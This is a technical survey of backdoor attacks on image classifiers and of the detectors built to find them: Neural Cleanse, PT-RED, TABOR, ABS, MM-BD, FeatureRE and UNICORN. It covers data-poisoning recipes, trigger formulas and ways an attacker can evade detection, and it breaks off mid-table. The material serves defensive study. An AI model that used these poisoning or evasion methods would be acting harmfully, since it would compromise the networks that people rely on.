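# Detecting backdoors in trained neural networks: what MM-BD, trigger inversion and decoupling defences assume about triggers

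## Backdoors in neural networks and what a defender can inspect

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that makes the network give an output chosen by an attacker whenever its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network performs as its user expects on all other inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test does not expose the backdoor. Many researchers also call backdoors trojans. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, but researchers have also planted backdoors in networks that handle speech, text and malware.

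The threat exists because few users train a network from scratch on data they collected themselves. Training needs large datasets and expensive hardware, so companies pay others to do it, download finished networks, or train on pictures gathered by strangers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor in a network it provides. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker with no access to the training process can do so by adding a few altered examples to the data.

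### From poisoned data to a triggered prediction

The best-known BadNets experiment used a public set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs and a network that classified signs as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. Gu and colleagues copied some of the stop-sign pictures, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, and relabelled each copy "speed limit". They then trained the network on the clean and altered pictures together, without changing its architecture. To fit all the labels, training had to find weights that classified ordinary signs correctly and also responded to the yellow square.

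The resulting network classified 89.3% of clean signs correctly on average, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. A customer who accepts any network that scores above some threshold on held-out pictures would have had little reason to reject this one. When a stop sign carried the yellow square, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign 90.3% of the time. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The average accuracy hides a larger drop on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose slightly. But a customer could notice this only by comparing the network with an honestly trained one, and a customer who already had an honest network would not need the delivered one.

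To see where a backdoor might leave a trace, it helps to split the network in two. The feature extractor, usually most of the layers, turns the image into a list of numbers called features. A small final classifier turns the features into one score per class, the logit. A function called the softmax then converts logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest logit wins. If g_c(x) is the logit of class c for an image x, the margin of that class is

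g_c(x) − max_{k≠c} g_k(x),

which is positive exactly when the network chooses c.

Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. These neurons remained after the researchers adapted the network to Swedish signs by retraining only its final layers on clean images. The Swedish version's accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. The backdoor could therefore be found inside the network, but the researchers found it by comparing clean and triggered images, and a defender has no triggered images.

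### Source classes, target classes and measures of success

The traffic-sign attack is a one-to-one attack, in which the trigger causes images from one source class (stop signs) to be classified as one target class (speed-limit signs). More generally, an attack combines a function B that inserts the trigger with a function c that maps an image's true label y to the label the attacker wants. A successfully backdoored network f satisfies f(x) = y on clean images and f(B(x)) = c(y) on triggered ones. In an all-to-one attack, c(y) is the same target t for every class. In an all-to-all attack, each class has a different target, usually the next class in the list, so that c(y) = y + 1. Gu and colleagues trained a network with an all-to-all backdoor on handwritten digits, using a few bright pixels in the corner as the trigger, and it gave over 99% of triggered digits the label the attacker intended.

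A one-to-one attack, which targets a single source class, is hard to confine to that class. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, cite earlier measurements in which a trigger trained on one class often redirected images of other classes too. They call this collateral damage, since the attacker did not intend it and it makes the backdoor less stealthy.

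Two numbers describe how well an attack works. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on images without a trigger. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images that receive the target label. For an all-to-one attack, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as

ASR = Pr[ f(B(x)) = t | y ≠ t ].

The condition y ≠ t excludes images that already belong to the target class, which would otherwise count as successes for the attacker whenever the network classified them correctly. For the same reason, only images of the source class are counted for a one-to-one attack.

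The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker altered, but published rates don't all use the whole set as the denominator. Turner and colleagues gave theirs as a share of one class in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. Their 6% is therefore 300 pictures, or 0.6% of the whole set.

Poisoning rates can be very low. When the same researchers reproduced the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, 75 relabelled pictures (0.15% of the data) were enough. Chen and colleagues attacked a face-recognition network by adding 57 pictures to a dataset of around 600,000 photographs. The added pictures showed faces with purple sunglasses pasted on, all labelled as one chosen person. The network then recognised more than 90% of test faces wearing the sunglasses as that person.

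### Kinds of trigger

Three simple formulas cover most of the triggers on which researchers test detectors. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, set them out side by side. Let x be the clean image, x̃ the triggered one, and ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel. A patch trigger replaces part of the image with a pattern u, and a mask m, equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, marks the place:

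x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ u.

The yellow square is a patch. A blended trigger mixes the pattern into the image with a strength α between 0 and 1:

x̃ = (1 − αm) ⊙ x + αm ⊙ u.

Setting α to 1 reproduces the patch. Chen and colleagues, who introduced blending, let the mask cover the whole picture and used a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise as the pattern. They also noticed that an attacker can use a faint pattern in the training data, where a human inspector is less likely to notice it, and a stronger one during the attack, so that it works more often.

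An additive trigger changes pixel values by a small amount v and leaves the picture underneath in place:

x̃ = [x + v]_c,

where the brackets stand for clipping the result to the permitted range of pixel values. "Small" here refers to the overall size of v (its Euclidean norm), so the change may be a faint chessboard across the entire image or an alteration to a single pixel. An additive trigger may therefore cover every pixel and still be nearly invisible, whereas a patch covers few pixels and may be garish.

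Other attacks do not fit these formulas. WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps each image slightly, moving its pixels along a smooth displacement field that is the same for every image. In a "noise mode", training also includes correctly labelled images warped by perturbed versions of that field, so that the network learns to respond only to the original warp.

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) describes the input-aware dynamic backdoor (IAD), which uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image. Training also penalises triggers that work on the wrong image. The trained networks correctly classified between 88% and 97% of images carrying a trigger made for another image, while nearly every trigger succeeded on the image it was made for.

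Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct and can use any of these patterns. Turner and colleagues took pictures from the target class, distorted them slightly so that their natural content became hard to classify, and added the trigger without changing the label, so the network came to rely on the trigger. The BadNets recipe is dirty-label poisoning, because a person who looked through the data would find stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs.

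The attacks also require different levels of access. Anyone who can contribute images to a training set can attempt a patch, blend or clean-label attack. IAD requires the attacker to control training, because it trains the trigger generator and the classifier together. Nguyen and Tran assume the same control for WaNet.

### What the defender holds

In the hardest case, the defender has only the trained network. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, explains that the programme concentrated on this case because organisations get their networks from vendors and public repositories and often cannot see the data behind them. Wang and colleagues work with a strict version of this case, in which the defender does not know whether there was an attack or what a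 trigger might look like, and has no clean network for the same task to compare with. Their defender also needs no clean pictures.

The defender can still read the weights, feed in any input, and observe the resulting features and logits. They can also search for inputs by optimisation, changing pixels step by step to raise a chosen logit. Reese and colleagues divide the methods their programme supported into weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the network, and trigger inversion, which searches for an input change that would act as a trigger. Weight analysis was fast but much less effective on large networks. Trigger inversion needed far more computation, but they judged it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds.

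A somewhat better-equipped defender also has a few clean samples of each class. Most detectors for trained networks assume the defender has such samples, including Neural Cleanse, an early method that looks for unusually small triggers. The defender can use these samples to check whether a candidate trigger makes the network assign ordinary pictures to the suspected target class, and to see which features the network normally uses to recognise a class. Most of the detectors that Wang and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10 used between 1 and 100 clean pictures per class.

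A defender who holds the poisoned training set and controls the training can try to produce a network without a backdoor, rather than decide whether a finished network contains one. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes a user who trains on pictures collected by a third party and has no clean set. It also assumes a weaker attacker, who can alter training examples but not the network's structure or loss function, which excludes IAD. A defence that works under these conditions may not help someone who has only downloaded a model.

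Some defences instead check each input for a trigger as it arrives, after deployment. This differs from model-level detection, in which the defender must decide whether the network itself contains a backdoor.

### Decoupling and maximum margin

The word "decoupling" has two meanings in this literature. Yang and colleagues use "feature decoupling" for methods that mask the features of a trained network to try to separate those used for ordinary classification from those used for the backdoor. These methods need a finished model and usually some clean samples. Huang and colleagues decouple the training itself, which requires the training data. They first train the feature extractor without labels and only then train the final classifier with labels, so that the network does not learn the trigger and the target label together. This report calls the first approach "feature decoupling" and the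 second "training decoupling".

The name MM-BD causes a similar confusion. MM stands for maximum margin, the highest value that a class's margin reaches over all allowed inputs, and the detector looks for a class whose maximum is suspiciously large. Describing the method as "min-max" mixes it up with the attacker's problem. An attacker who knows about MM-BD and wants to evade it must choose weights that minimise the target class's maximum margin. Wang and colleagues use "min-max" for that task.

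### How detection is scored

Researchers score a detector by training a set of networks, some with backdoors and some without, and running it on each. Wang and colleagues count a detection as successful only if the detector flags a backdoored network and also identifies the correct target class. This is stricter than requiring only a flag, but reasonable, because a detector that identifies the wrong class has probably responded to something other than the trigger. Requiring a single target class does not suit all-to-all attacks, in which every class is a target. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* describes a competition with separate tracks for detecting backdoors, predicting their target labels and reconstructing their triggers.

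A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, which is measured on clean networks. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Wang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse caught 96.7% of the networks with an all-to-one BadNets patch but also flagged 43.3% of the clean ones. Each percentage comes from 30 networks, so changing one verdict shifts it by more than three points. For TinyImageNet, a larger image dataset on which training takes much longer, they tested only ten networks of each kind. With so few networks, small differences between detectors are probably not meaningful.

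A false alarm can also point to a real weakness in the network. Reese and colleagues found that honestly trained networks often develop "natural trojans", shortcuts learned from the data, such as an association between cows and grass. An attacker could exploit some of them much like a planted trigger, yet the scoring counts a detector as mistaken when it finds one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without some assumption about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Detection therefore depends on an assumption about how a planted trigger differs from an ordinary feature. According to NIST, the most common assumption has been that the trigger is a fixed pattern.

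## The assumption that the trigger is a small change to the input

Making an ordinary image classifier label pictures of every other class "cat" takes a large change to the pictures. If an attacker has planted a backdoor with "cat" as the target class, adding the trigger is enough, and attackers usually keep triggers small so that people do not notice them. A defender can therefore measure, for each class, the smallest change that makes the network assign pictures from all the other classes to it, and check whether one class needs an unusually small change. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) used this reasoning in one of the first detectors for trained networks. Most later trigger-inversion methods start from the Neural Cleanse formulation, according to *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023).

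The reasoning rests on an inequality. Let |T| be the size of the attacker's trigger and δ_t the size of the smallest change that sends all pictures to the target class t. The trigger is itself a change of this kind, so

δ_t ≤ |T|.

No such limit applies to a class the attacker did not target, so its smallest change should be much larger.

### Searching for the smallest mask

Neural Cleanse uses the patch formula, with its mask m and pattern u, but allows mask entries of any value between 0 and 1, so that an optimiser can adjust them gradually. For each class t, the defender takes a set of clean pictures x and solves

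minimise over m and u:  ℓ(t, f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ u)) + λ|m|.

The first term is the classification loss, which is low when the network f gives the altered pictures the label t. The second term, |m|, is the sum of all the mask entries and penalises large triggers. The weight λ balances the two terms. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the network still labelled more than 99% of the clean pictures t when the trigger was added. The defender repeats the search for every class, so a ten-class network yields ten masks. For a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, the search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours for all of them.

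Because mask entries can be fractions, |m| depends on the trigger's opacity as well as its area. A mask of 0.01 on each of the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture has a size of about 10, the same as an opaque patch of ten pixels. A faint trigger that covers the whole picture can therefore count as small.

The search often finds a smaller trigger than the attacker's. In one face-recognition network, the attacker's square covered 576 pixels, and the search returned a mask of size 171. In another, the attacker had designed the trigger to activate particular neurons. That trigger had size 3,481, while the recovered one had size 311 and was in a different part of the picture. A recovered trigger is therefore better evidence of which class the attacker targeted than of what the attacker's trigger looks like.

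### Testing whether one mask is abnormally small

The search returns a mask for every class, even in a clean network. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), who introduced the later detector *TABOR*, point out that the optimisation can always settle on some local solution. The defender must therefore decide whether the smallest mask is small enough to be suspicious.

Suppose that the ten masks have sizes 20, 80, 85, 90, 92, 95, 98, 100, 104 and 110 (invented numbers). The median is 93.5. The distances from the median, in order of size, are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 4.5, 6.5, 8.5, 10.5, 13.5, 16.5 and 73.5, and their own median is 7.5. This second median is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Neural Cleanse multiplies it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution, and calculates an anomaly index for each mask:

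anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The smallest mask has an index of 73.5 / 11.1, or about 6.6, and the next smallest has an index of 1.2. The defender flags only unusually small masks with an index above 2, and so reports a backdoor that targets the class with the smallest mask.

Medians are useful here because a single extreme value barely moves them. If the test used the mean and standard deviation of the same ten numbers, the smallest mask would be only 2.7 standard deviations from the mean, because that mask itself inflates the standard deviation. Even with medians, the test would miss the backdoor if the target class needed a mask of size 75, since its index would be about 1.7, below the threshold.

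Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one. But in the backdoored network that recognises 1,283 faces, the test flagged 23 classes besides the true target. The researchers argue that this does little harm, since these classes are easier to attack and repairing them lowers accuracy by less than 1%. That is reasonable for someone repairing a network, but less so for someone checking whether a supplier is dishonest.

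The threshold itself causes some false alarms. An index of 2 corresponds to roughly 95% confidence about a single mask, but the defender tests one mask per class. If mask sizes in a clean network followed a normal distribution, each would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median, and a ten-class network would have about a one-in-five chance of raising a false alarm. This is only a rough guide, because real mask sizes do not follow a normal distribution exactly.

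### Three separate premises

Neural Cleanse makes three assumptions that can fail independently: that the trigger is one fixed pattern in the same place on every picture, that it covers few pixels, and that it works on pictures from nearly all classes. It needs the last assumption because its search uses pictures from every class except the suspected target.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the size assumption by enlarging a white square on traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels. Once the square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, the target class's mask was no longer unusually small. The limit was 18% of the picture for handwritten digits and 39% for the 1,283 faces. The limit depends on how much an input must change to be classified as an untargeted class, and they expect this change to be larger when a network has more classes.

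They also planted nine identical squares in different positions, each a trigger for the same class. A single search found only one of them, and they needed three rounds of detection and repair to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%. Such an attack does not hide the target class, but removing one recovered trigger may leave others in place.

### PT-RED and small additive changes

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, replaced the mask with a change v that they add to every picture. They also search separately for each pair of source and target classes, so they do not need the trigger to work on all classes. Later comparisons call this detector PT-RED.

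For a source class s and a target class t, the search starts with v = 0 and changes v step by step to raise the average probability of t on clean pictures of s. It stops when the network labels 80% of those pictures as t, and the defender records the Euclidean norm of v. A network with K classes has K(K − 1) such pairs, or 90 when K is 10. The defender takes the reciprocal r of each norm, so a suspiciously small change gives a large value.

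The next step is to work out what values to expect without a backdoor. One target class can account for at most K − 1 pairs, so Xiang and colleagues set aside the nine largest reciprocals and fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the other 81. If G is the fitted cumulative distribution, the probability that a clean network would produce a value as large as the observed maximum is

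p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K−1)).

The researchers report a backdoor when p is below 0.05. The exponent corrects for the number of pairs, which the Neural Cleanse threshold does not do. When they fitted the curve to all 90 values instead of setting aside the largest, the detection rate fell from between 92% and 100% to between 44% and 52%.

Making an additive trigger stronger did not hide it from PT-RED. Xiang and colleagues raised the norm of a chessboard pattern from 0.2 to 1.2 and still detected all 25 attacks. The networks had learned to respond to the pattern at a fraction of its training strength, so the search recovered chessboards with a norm of about 0.10. Class pairs without a backdoor needed a perturbation with a norm of about 1.24.

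A patch can be a much larger change. Turning nine black pixels white adds 1 to each of their three colour channels, which gives a norm of √27, or about 5.2. That is roughly four times what an ordinary pair of classes needed in the chessboard test. A weaker addition might also set off the backdoor, but PT-RED's additive search failed on patch attacks. Xiang and colleagues detected them only when they searched in the features of the network's first layer instead. PT-RED also excludes visible objects as triggers, such as a pair of glasses on a face. The same researchers built a separate detector for those, described in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019).

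### TABOR and ABS

TABOR, by Guo and colleagues, keeps the mask and pattern but searches only for geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the picture. They reason that a trigger in the middle would probably cover something important, such as the number on a speed-limit sign. The method adds penalties to the Neural Cleanse objective for masks that are large, scattered or placed over key features of the picture, and it judges the resulting triggers by a broader measure of quality than size. This is meant to avoid small changes that fool the network but have nothing to do with an attacker. However, it requires a stronger assumption about where attackers put their triggers and what shape they choose.

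Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS* (artificial brain stimulation), start with the neurons instead. The defender sets a neuron's activation to different levels and observes the network's outputs. If the score of one class rises sharply whatever the input picture, the defender suspects that neuron and searches for a trigger that would exploit it to confirm this, as the Purdue University doctoral thesis *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks* explains. Liu and colleagues needed only one picture per class and reported detection rates above 90% in most cases.

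ABS therefore adds the premise that a few neurons carry the backdoor. The evidence from Neural Cleanse is mixed. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that the attack still worked when they silenced all but the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the trigger. But to disable the backdoor in their traffic-sign network, they had to silence about 30% of the neurons in that layer. Xiang and colleagues doubt a similar premise behind a method that prunes neurons, arguing that nothing in ordinary training encourages a network to use separate neurons for the backdoor and for normal work.

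### Matched and mismatched triggers

Wang, Xiang and colleagues, who developed MM-BD, ran all four detectors on the same CIFAR-10 networks, 30 for each attack and 30 clean. They also included META, which trains a second classifier on examples of clean and backdoored networks, and TND, another inversion method that restricts the trigger's shape or colour. Each attack had either one source class or nine. The table gives percentages, with the figure for one source class before the slash and the figure for nine after it.

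| Detector | Clean networks flagged | Chessboard (additive) | One pixel (additive) | BadNets patch | Single-colour patch | Blended patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 43.3 | 66.7 / 100 | 56.7 / 36.7 | 93.3 / 96.7 | 90.0 / 76.7 | 36.7 / 33.3 |
| TABOR | 30.0 | 70.0 / 93.3 | 73.3 / 93.3 | 63.3 / 73.3 | 26.7 / 66.7 | 73.3 / 86.7 |
| ABS | 6.7 | 26.7 / 66.7 | 66.7 / 80.0 | 46.7 / 96.7 | 73.3 / 46.7 | 80.0 / 90.0 |
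| PT-RED | 23.3 | 100 / 96.7 | 93.3 / 100 | 23.3 / 13.3 | 16.7 / 23.3 | 46.7 / 63.3 |
| META | 26.7 | 76.7 / 60.0 | 10.0 / 6.7 | 83.3 / 83.3 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 76.7 / 86.7 |
| TND | 50.0 | 10.0 / 26.7 | 46.7 / 83.3 | 20.0 / 33.3 | 6.7 / 3.3 | 40.0 / 56.7 |

PT-RED detected between 96.7% and 100% of the chessboard attacks, which match its assumption about triggers, but only between 13.3% and 23.3% of the BadNets attacks, which do not. Neural Cleanse did best on patches, but it also detected every chessboard attack that used nine source classes, perhaps because a faint mask over the whole picture can have a small total size.

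The trigger's size alone does not explain the results. Neural Cleanse detected only 36.7% of one-pixel attacks with nine source classes, even though their trigger covers almost none of the image. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between replacing a pixel's value and adding to it. TABOR's developers designed it for opaque patches, but it did worse than Neural Cleanse on both kinds of opaque patch and much better than Neural Cleanse on blended patches.

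The false alarm rates make several of these detectors hard to use. Neural Cleanse has a high rate, but its successes still have some value, because an alarm unrelated to the trigger would name the right target class only about one time in ten. However, a defender who discarded every flagged network would throw away many good ones. On TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse flagged seven of ten clean networks. Accepting an alarm from either PT-RED or ABS raised the detection rate to at least 56.7% on every attack, about as good overall as MM-BD alone, but it flagged a third of the clean networks.

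False alarm rates also vary between studies. Xiang and colleagues found no false alarms for PT-RED in 25 clean networks and four in 25 for Neural Cleanse with its default settings, whereas PT-RED raised seven in 30 here. The amount of clean data may explain part of the difference for Neural Cleanse, since its developers used whole training sets, while Wang, Xiang and colleagues used ten images per class on CIFAR-10 and one per class on the other datasets. A rival's choice of settings is less likely to explain PT-RED's poor results, because three of the researchers behind the comparison had developed PT-RED. Some of the alarms may be due to natural trojans. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found small patches that act as triggers in networks nobody had attacked.

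### Attacks on a single source class

If a trigger works only on cars, a single mask that turns every other class into trucks must also redirect eight classes that the attacker ignored. That mask may be as large as the masks for classes that weren't the attacker's target. Xiang and colleagues observed this with additive triggers. With default settings, Neural Cleanse detected all 25 chessboard attacks with nine source classes, but only 16% of chessboard attacks with one source class and 36% of single-source attacks that changed four pixels. PT-RED detected 92% of both single-source types.

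The later comparison is less clear-cut, since Neural Cleanse detected 93.3% of single-source BadNets attacks, almost as many as with nine source classes. Collateral damage is a likely explanation, because many attacks trained with one source class also work on images from several other classes. Xiang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could prevent this by adding correctly labelled images of the other classes, with the trigger, to the training data. Single-source attacks can therefore probably be harder to detect than tests without this precaution suggest.

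Searching each pair of classes separately avoids the problem. Wang, Yao and colleagues also proposed this for Neural Cleanse and tested it successfully on handwritten digits. In tests by Xiang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, PT-RED's pairwise search took 698 seconds, against 912 for Neural Cleanse, because each search used pictures from only one class. But 100 classes make 9,900 pairs, which Wang, Xiang and colleagues considered infeasible for repeated experiments. On their larger datasets they ran PT-RED with one search per target class, which again assumes that the trigger works on nearly all classes.

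Shen and colleagues introduced K-Arm optimisation in 2021 to search for source classes without completing every search. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play next. The defender similarly chooses among candidate classes or pairs of classes, running a few optimisation steps on a candidate and checking how promising its trigger looks. The defender then concentrates on the best candidates while occasionally trying others, and can estimate the source classes along with the target class. Wang, Xiang and colleagues call K-Arm complicated and did not include it in their comparison, so their results do not show how it would have performed on the same networks. K-Arm relaxes only the assumption about source classes and, as Wang, Mei and colleagues point out, still searches for a small, fixed pattern of pixels.

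### Triggers that change with the picture

WaNet does not fit the fixed-pattern premise, because the same warp changes the pixel values of each picture differently. Shifting pixels changes their values considerably at the edge of a dark car but hardly at all in a plain blue sky. No single mask and pattern can reproduce this on every picture. The change is also not small in area. Tao and colleagues found that it covers almost the entire picture, although a person can hardly see it.

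A defender facing a network trained in WaNet's noise mode would also have to estimate the attacker's warp precisely, which Wang, Xiang and colleagues consider almost impossible in practice.

Input-aware triggers can escape detection even when each one alters only a limited number of pixels, because the attacker trains the network to ignore a trigger made for a different picture. Neural Cleanse searches for a single pattern that works on many pictures, and this training removes such patterns. PT-RED searches one pair of classes at a time, and K-Arm chooses pairs more efficiently, but neither solves the problem, because two pictures of the same class still need different triggers.

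Photo filters cause a similar problem, because the change they make to a pixel depends on its original colour. Wang, Mei and colleagues attribute all these failures to defining triggers as patterns of pixels. A weaker size penalty would not help, because the formula (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ u cannot express a warp, however large the mask is.

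## The assumption that the trigger has its own direction in feature space

Triggers such as warps and photo filters change each picture's pixels differently, but the attacker trained the network to give all the altered pictures the same label. Somewhere in its layers, the network must therefore turn these different changes into similar evidence for the target class. A defender who cannot describe such a trigger in pixels may still be able to describe its effect on the features.

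*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduced FeatureRE, a detector that searches for this effect. Their 2023 follow-up, UNICORN, also searches for a representation of the picture in which the trigger is simple.

### FeatureRE and the trigger hyperplane

Let A be the feature extractor, which gives the features a = A(x) of a picture x, and let B be the rest of the network. FeatureRE normally splits the network at the last convolutional layer. Its premise is that the activations representing the trigger are orthogonal to all the others, so that changing the rest of the picture does not affect them. If the trigger always sets the same neurons to the same values, the features of all triggered pictures lie in the set

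H = {a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ u},

where the mask m now marks neurons instead of pixels, and u holds their values. Suppose a layer has four neurons and the trigger sets the last one to 9. A triggered dog might then have the features (2, 0, 5, 9) and a triggered ship (7, 1, 0, 9). The researchers call H a hyperplane, although strictly a hyperplane fixes only one number, and H fixes one for every neuron in the mask.

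To support the premise, the researchers trained CIFAR-10 networks with six attacks, including BadNets, WaNet and IAD, and plotted the features in three dimensions. Two axes showed the main variation among clean pictures. The third showed the overall activation of the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor. Most triggered pictures had similar values on this axis, while clean pictures did not. But the researchers had chosen those neurons because they responded to the trigger, so some separation would appear in any case. The third axis also shows only the length of a vector of activations, and vectors that point in very different directions can have the same length.

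A defender has no triggered pictures, so FeatureRE must learn a transformation F that produces them. F is a U-Net, a type of neural network that takes in a picture and outputs another of the same size. For a suspected target class t, the defender solves

minimise over F and m:  ℓ(t, B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ u)),  where u = mean of m ⊙ A(F(x)).

The search requires the transformed picture to stay close to the original, the masked activations to vary little from one transformed picture to the next, and the mask to cover at most 5% of the features. F can change every pixel and change each picture differently, as long as the average change is small.

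The defender then takes the features of clean pictures, overwrites the masked activations with u, and reports a backdoor if the network assigns more than 80% of the results to class t. This test edits the features directly, as the appendix to *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* explains, so FeatureRE can report a backdoor even if the pictures that F produces would not fool the network. Clean networks can also have patterns that push most pictures into one class, so FeatureRE uses a further check from another detector to distinguish these from planted triggers.

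FeatureRE can also handle all-to-all attacks because, unlike Neural Cleanse, it does not look for one class that differs from the rest. It detected nine out of ten such attacks.

### UNICORN and the space where the trigger is simple

UNICORN keeps the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but applies them after converting the picture into another representation:

x̃ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ u).

The function φ converts the picture, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, the formula is the ordinary patch formula. Other choices of φ help with changes such as a sepia filter, which alters the red, green and blue values of each pixel by different amounts. But if φ separates brightness from colour, the filter only replaces the colour part with one fixed shade of brown.

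The defender doesn't know the right φ, so UNICORN trains two U-Nets, P and Q, to approximate φ and its inverse. Applying P and then Q to a clean picture must return nearly the same picture. The mask may cover about 10% of the new representation, and the triggered picture must look similar to the original. Wang, Mei and colleagues argue that searching for the transformation alone would still find general changes unrelated to the planted backdoor, so they add a condition on the features.

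This condition divides the activations into a compromised part, A_c, which may include at most 10% of them, and a benign part, A_b. It assumes that A_c has roughly the same value, S, for every triggered picture, and that the network predicts t whenever A_c is close to S, whatever the value of A_b. During the search, UNICORN combines A_c from a triggered picture with A_b from a different clean picture, and penalises the trigger if the network does not assign the combination to t. This penalty does not directly require A_c to be the same for every triggered picture, whereas FeatureRE limits how much it varies.

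UNICORN seems to need both the feature condition and the learned transformation. On one architecture, the recovered triggers worked on 94.25% of pictures on average with the feature condition and 64.56% without it. Adding the condition to Neural Cleanse, which has no learned transformation, raised its detection accuracy on a filter attack only from 52.5% to 55%. UNICORN tests its final trigger on whole pictures and reports a backdoor if the trigger succeeds on more than 90% of them for any class.

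### Whether a successful attack needs separate activations

Wang, Mei and colleagues derive this separation from the conditions for a successful attack. A network with high clean accuracy must extract ordinary features well, so different content must produce different benign activations. A high attack success rate means that the network predicts the target class when it detects the trigger, regardless of the content. They add that the trigger causes a specific internal representation, and conclude that the compromised activations alone can determine the prediction.

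The claim about a specific representation is empirical, and neither accuracy figure establishes it. Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. For example, a network could add up ten features and answer "cat" if the sum is positive and "dog" if it is negative. If every dog has the value −1 for all ten features and every cat has +1, a trigger that adds 2 to each feature turns a dog's values into a cat's.

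This network has perfect clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 100%, and all triggered dogs have identical features. But if a defender copies one of the ten features from a triggered dog to an ordinary dog, the features sum to 1 − 9 = −8, and the network still outputs "dog". No single feature controls the output, and the trigger moves the features in exactly the direction that separates dogs from cats.

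A high ASR therefore shows that the trigger dominates the output on pictures that contain it, which is weaker than orthogonality. The test also needs the limit on the mask. Without it, even a clean network would pass, because replacing all of a dog's features with a cat's would make the network classify the picture as a cat. The substantive claim is that a small group of neurons can override all the others. Literal orthogonality adds little to this, because if each neuron belongs to either the compromised group or the benign group, the two vectors have a dot product of zero in any network.

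Some direct evidence for that claim comes from a CIFAR-10 network with a patch trigger. The researchers kept the compromised activations and replaced the benign ones with those of 100 random clean images. The network still predicted the target class 95.32% of the time. This supports the assumption for a simple trigger in one network, but it doesn't show that warping or input-aware triggers work the same way.

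Wang, Mei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about FeatureRE and trains the network to avoid orthogonal trigger features. FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.34% to 87.36%, and ASR from 99.98% to 93.67%. They take these losses to confirm that a backdoor without separate features must harm the network's performance. The experiment shows this harm for one way of training the attack, but another way might do less harm. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites two attacks by Qi and colleagues as counterexamples to the idea that poisoned and clean pictures form separate clusters.

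In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) use "orthogonality" in a different sense, to describe the angle between the gradients of the backdoor task and the clean task. These gradients are the directions in which each task changes the network's weights during training. The paper treats an angle of about 70 degrees as orthogonal. If the angle is large, learning to classify clean pictures does little to erase the backdoor. This helps explain why backdoors survive training, but it does not prove that the trigger has its own neurons in the last layer.

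They also treat orthogonality as a matter of degree in their study of 14 attacks. Composite attacks, which use a combination of ordinary features as the trigger, have low orthogonality and evade most of the tested defences. Limiting an attack to one source class also lowers orthogonality, because the network uses that class's ordinary features as part of the trigger. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a mathematical analysis of backdoor attacks, assumes near-orthogonality rather than deriving it.

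### Detection results

The main tests of both detectors used 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks for each attack, 20 clean networks, and ten clean pictures per class. The table shows how many networks each detector flagged.

| Detector | Patch (of 20) | Photo filter (of 20) | WaNet (of 20) | IAD (of 20) | Clean networks (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 19 | 2 | 8 | not tested | 1 |
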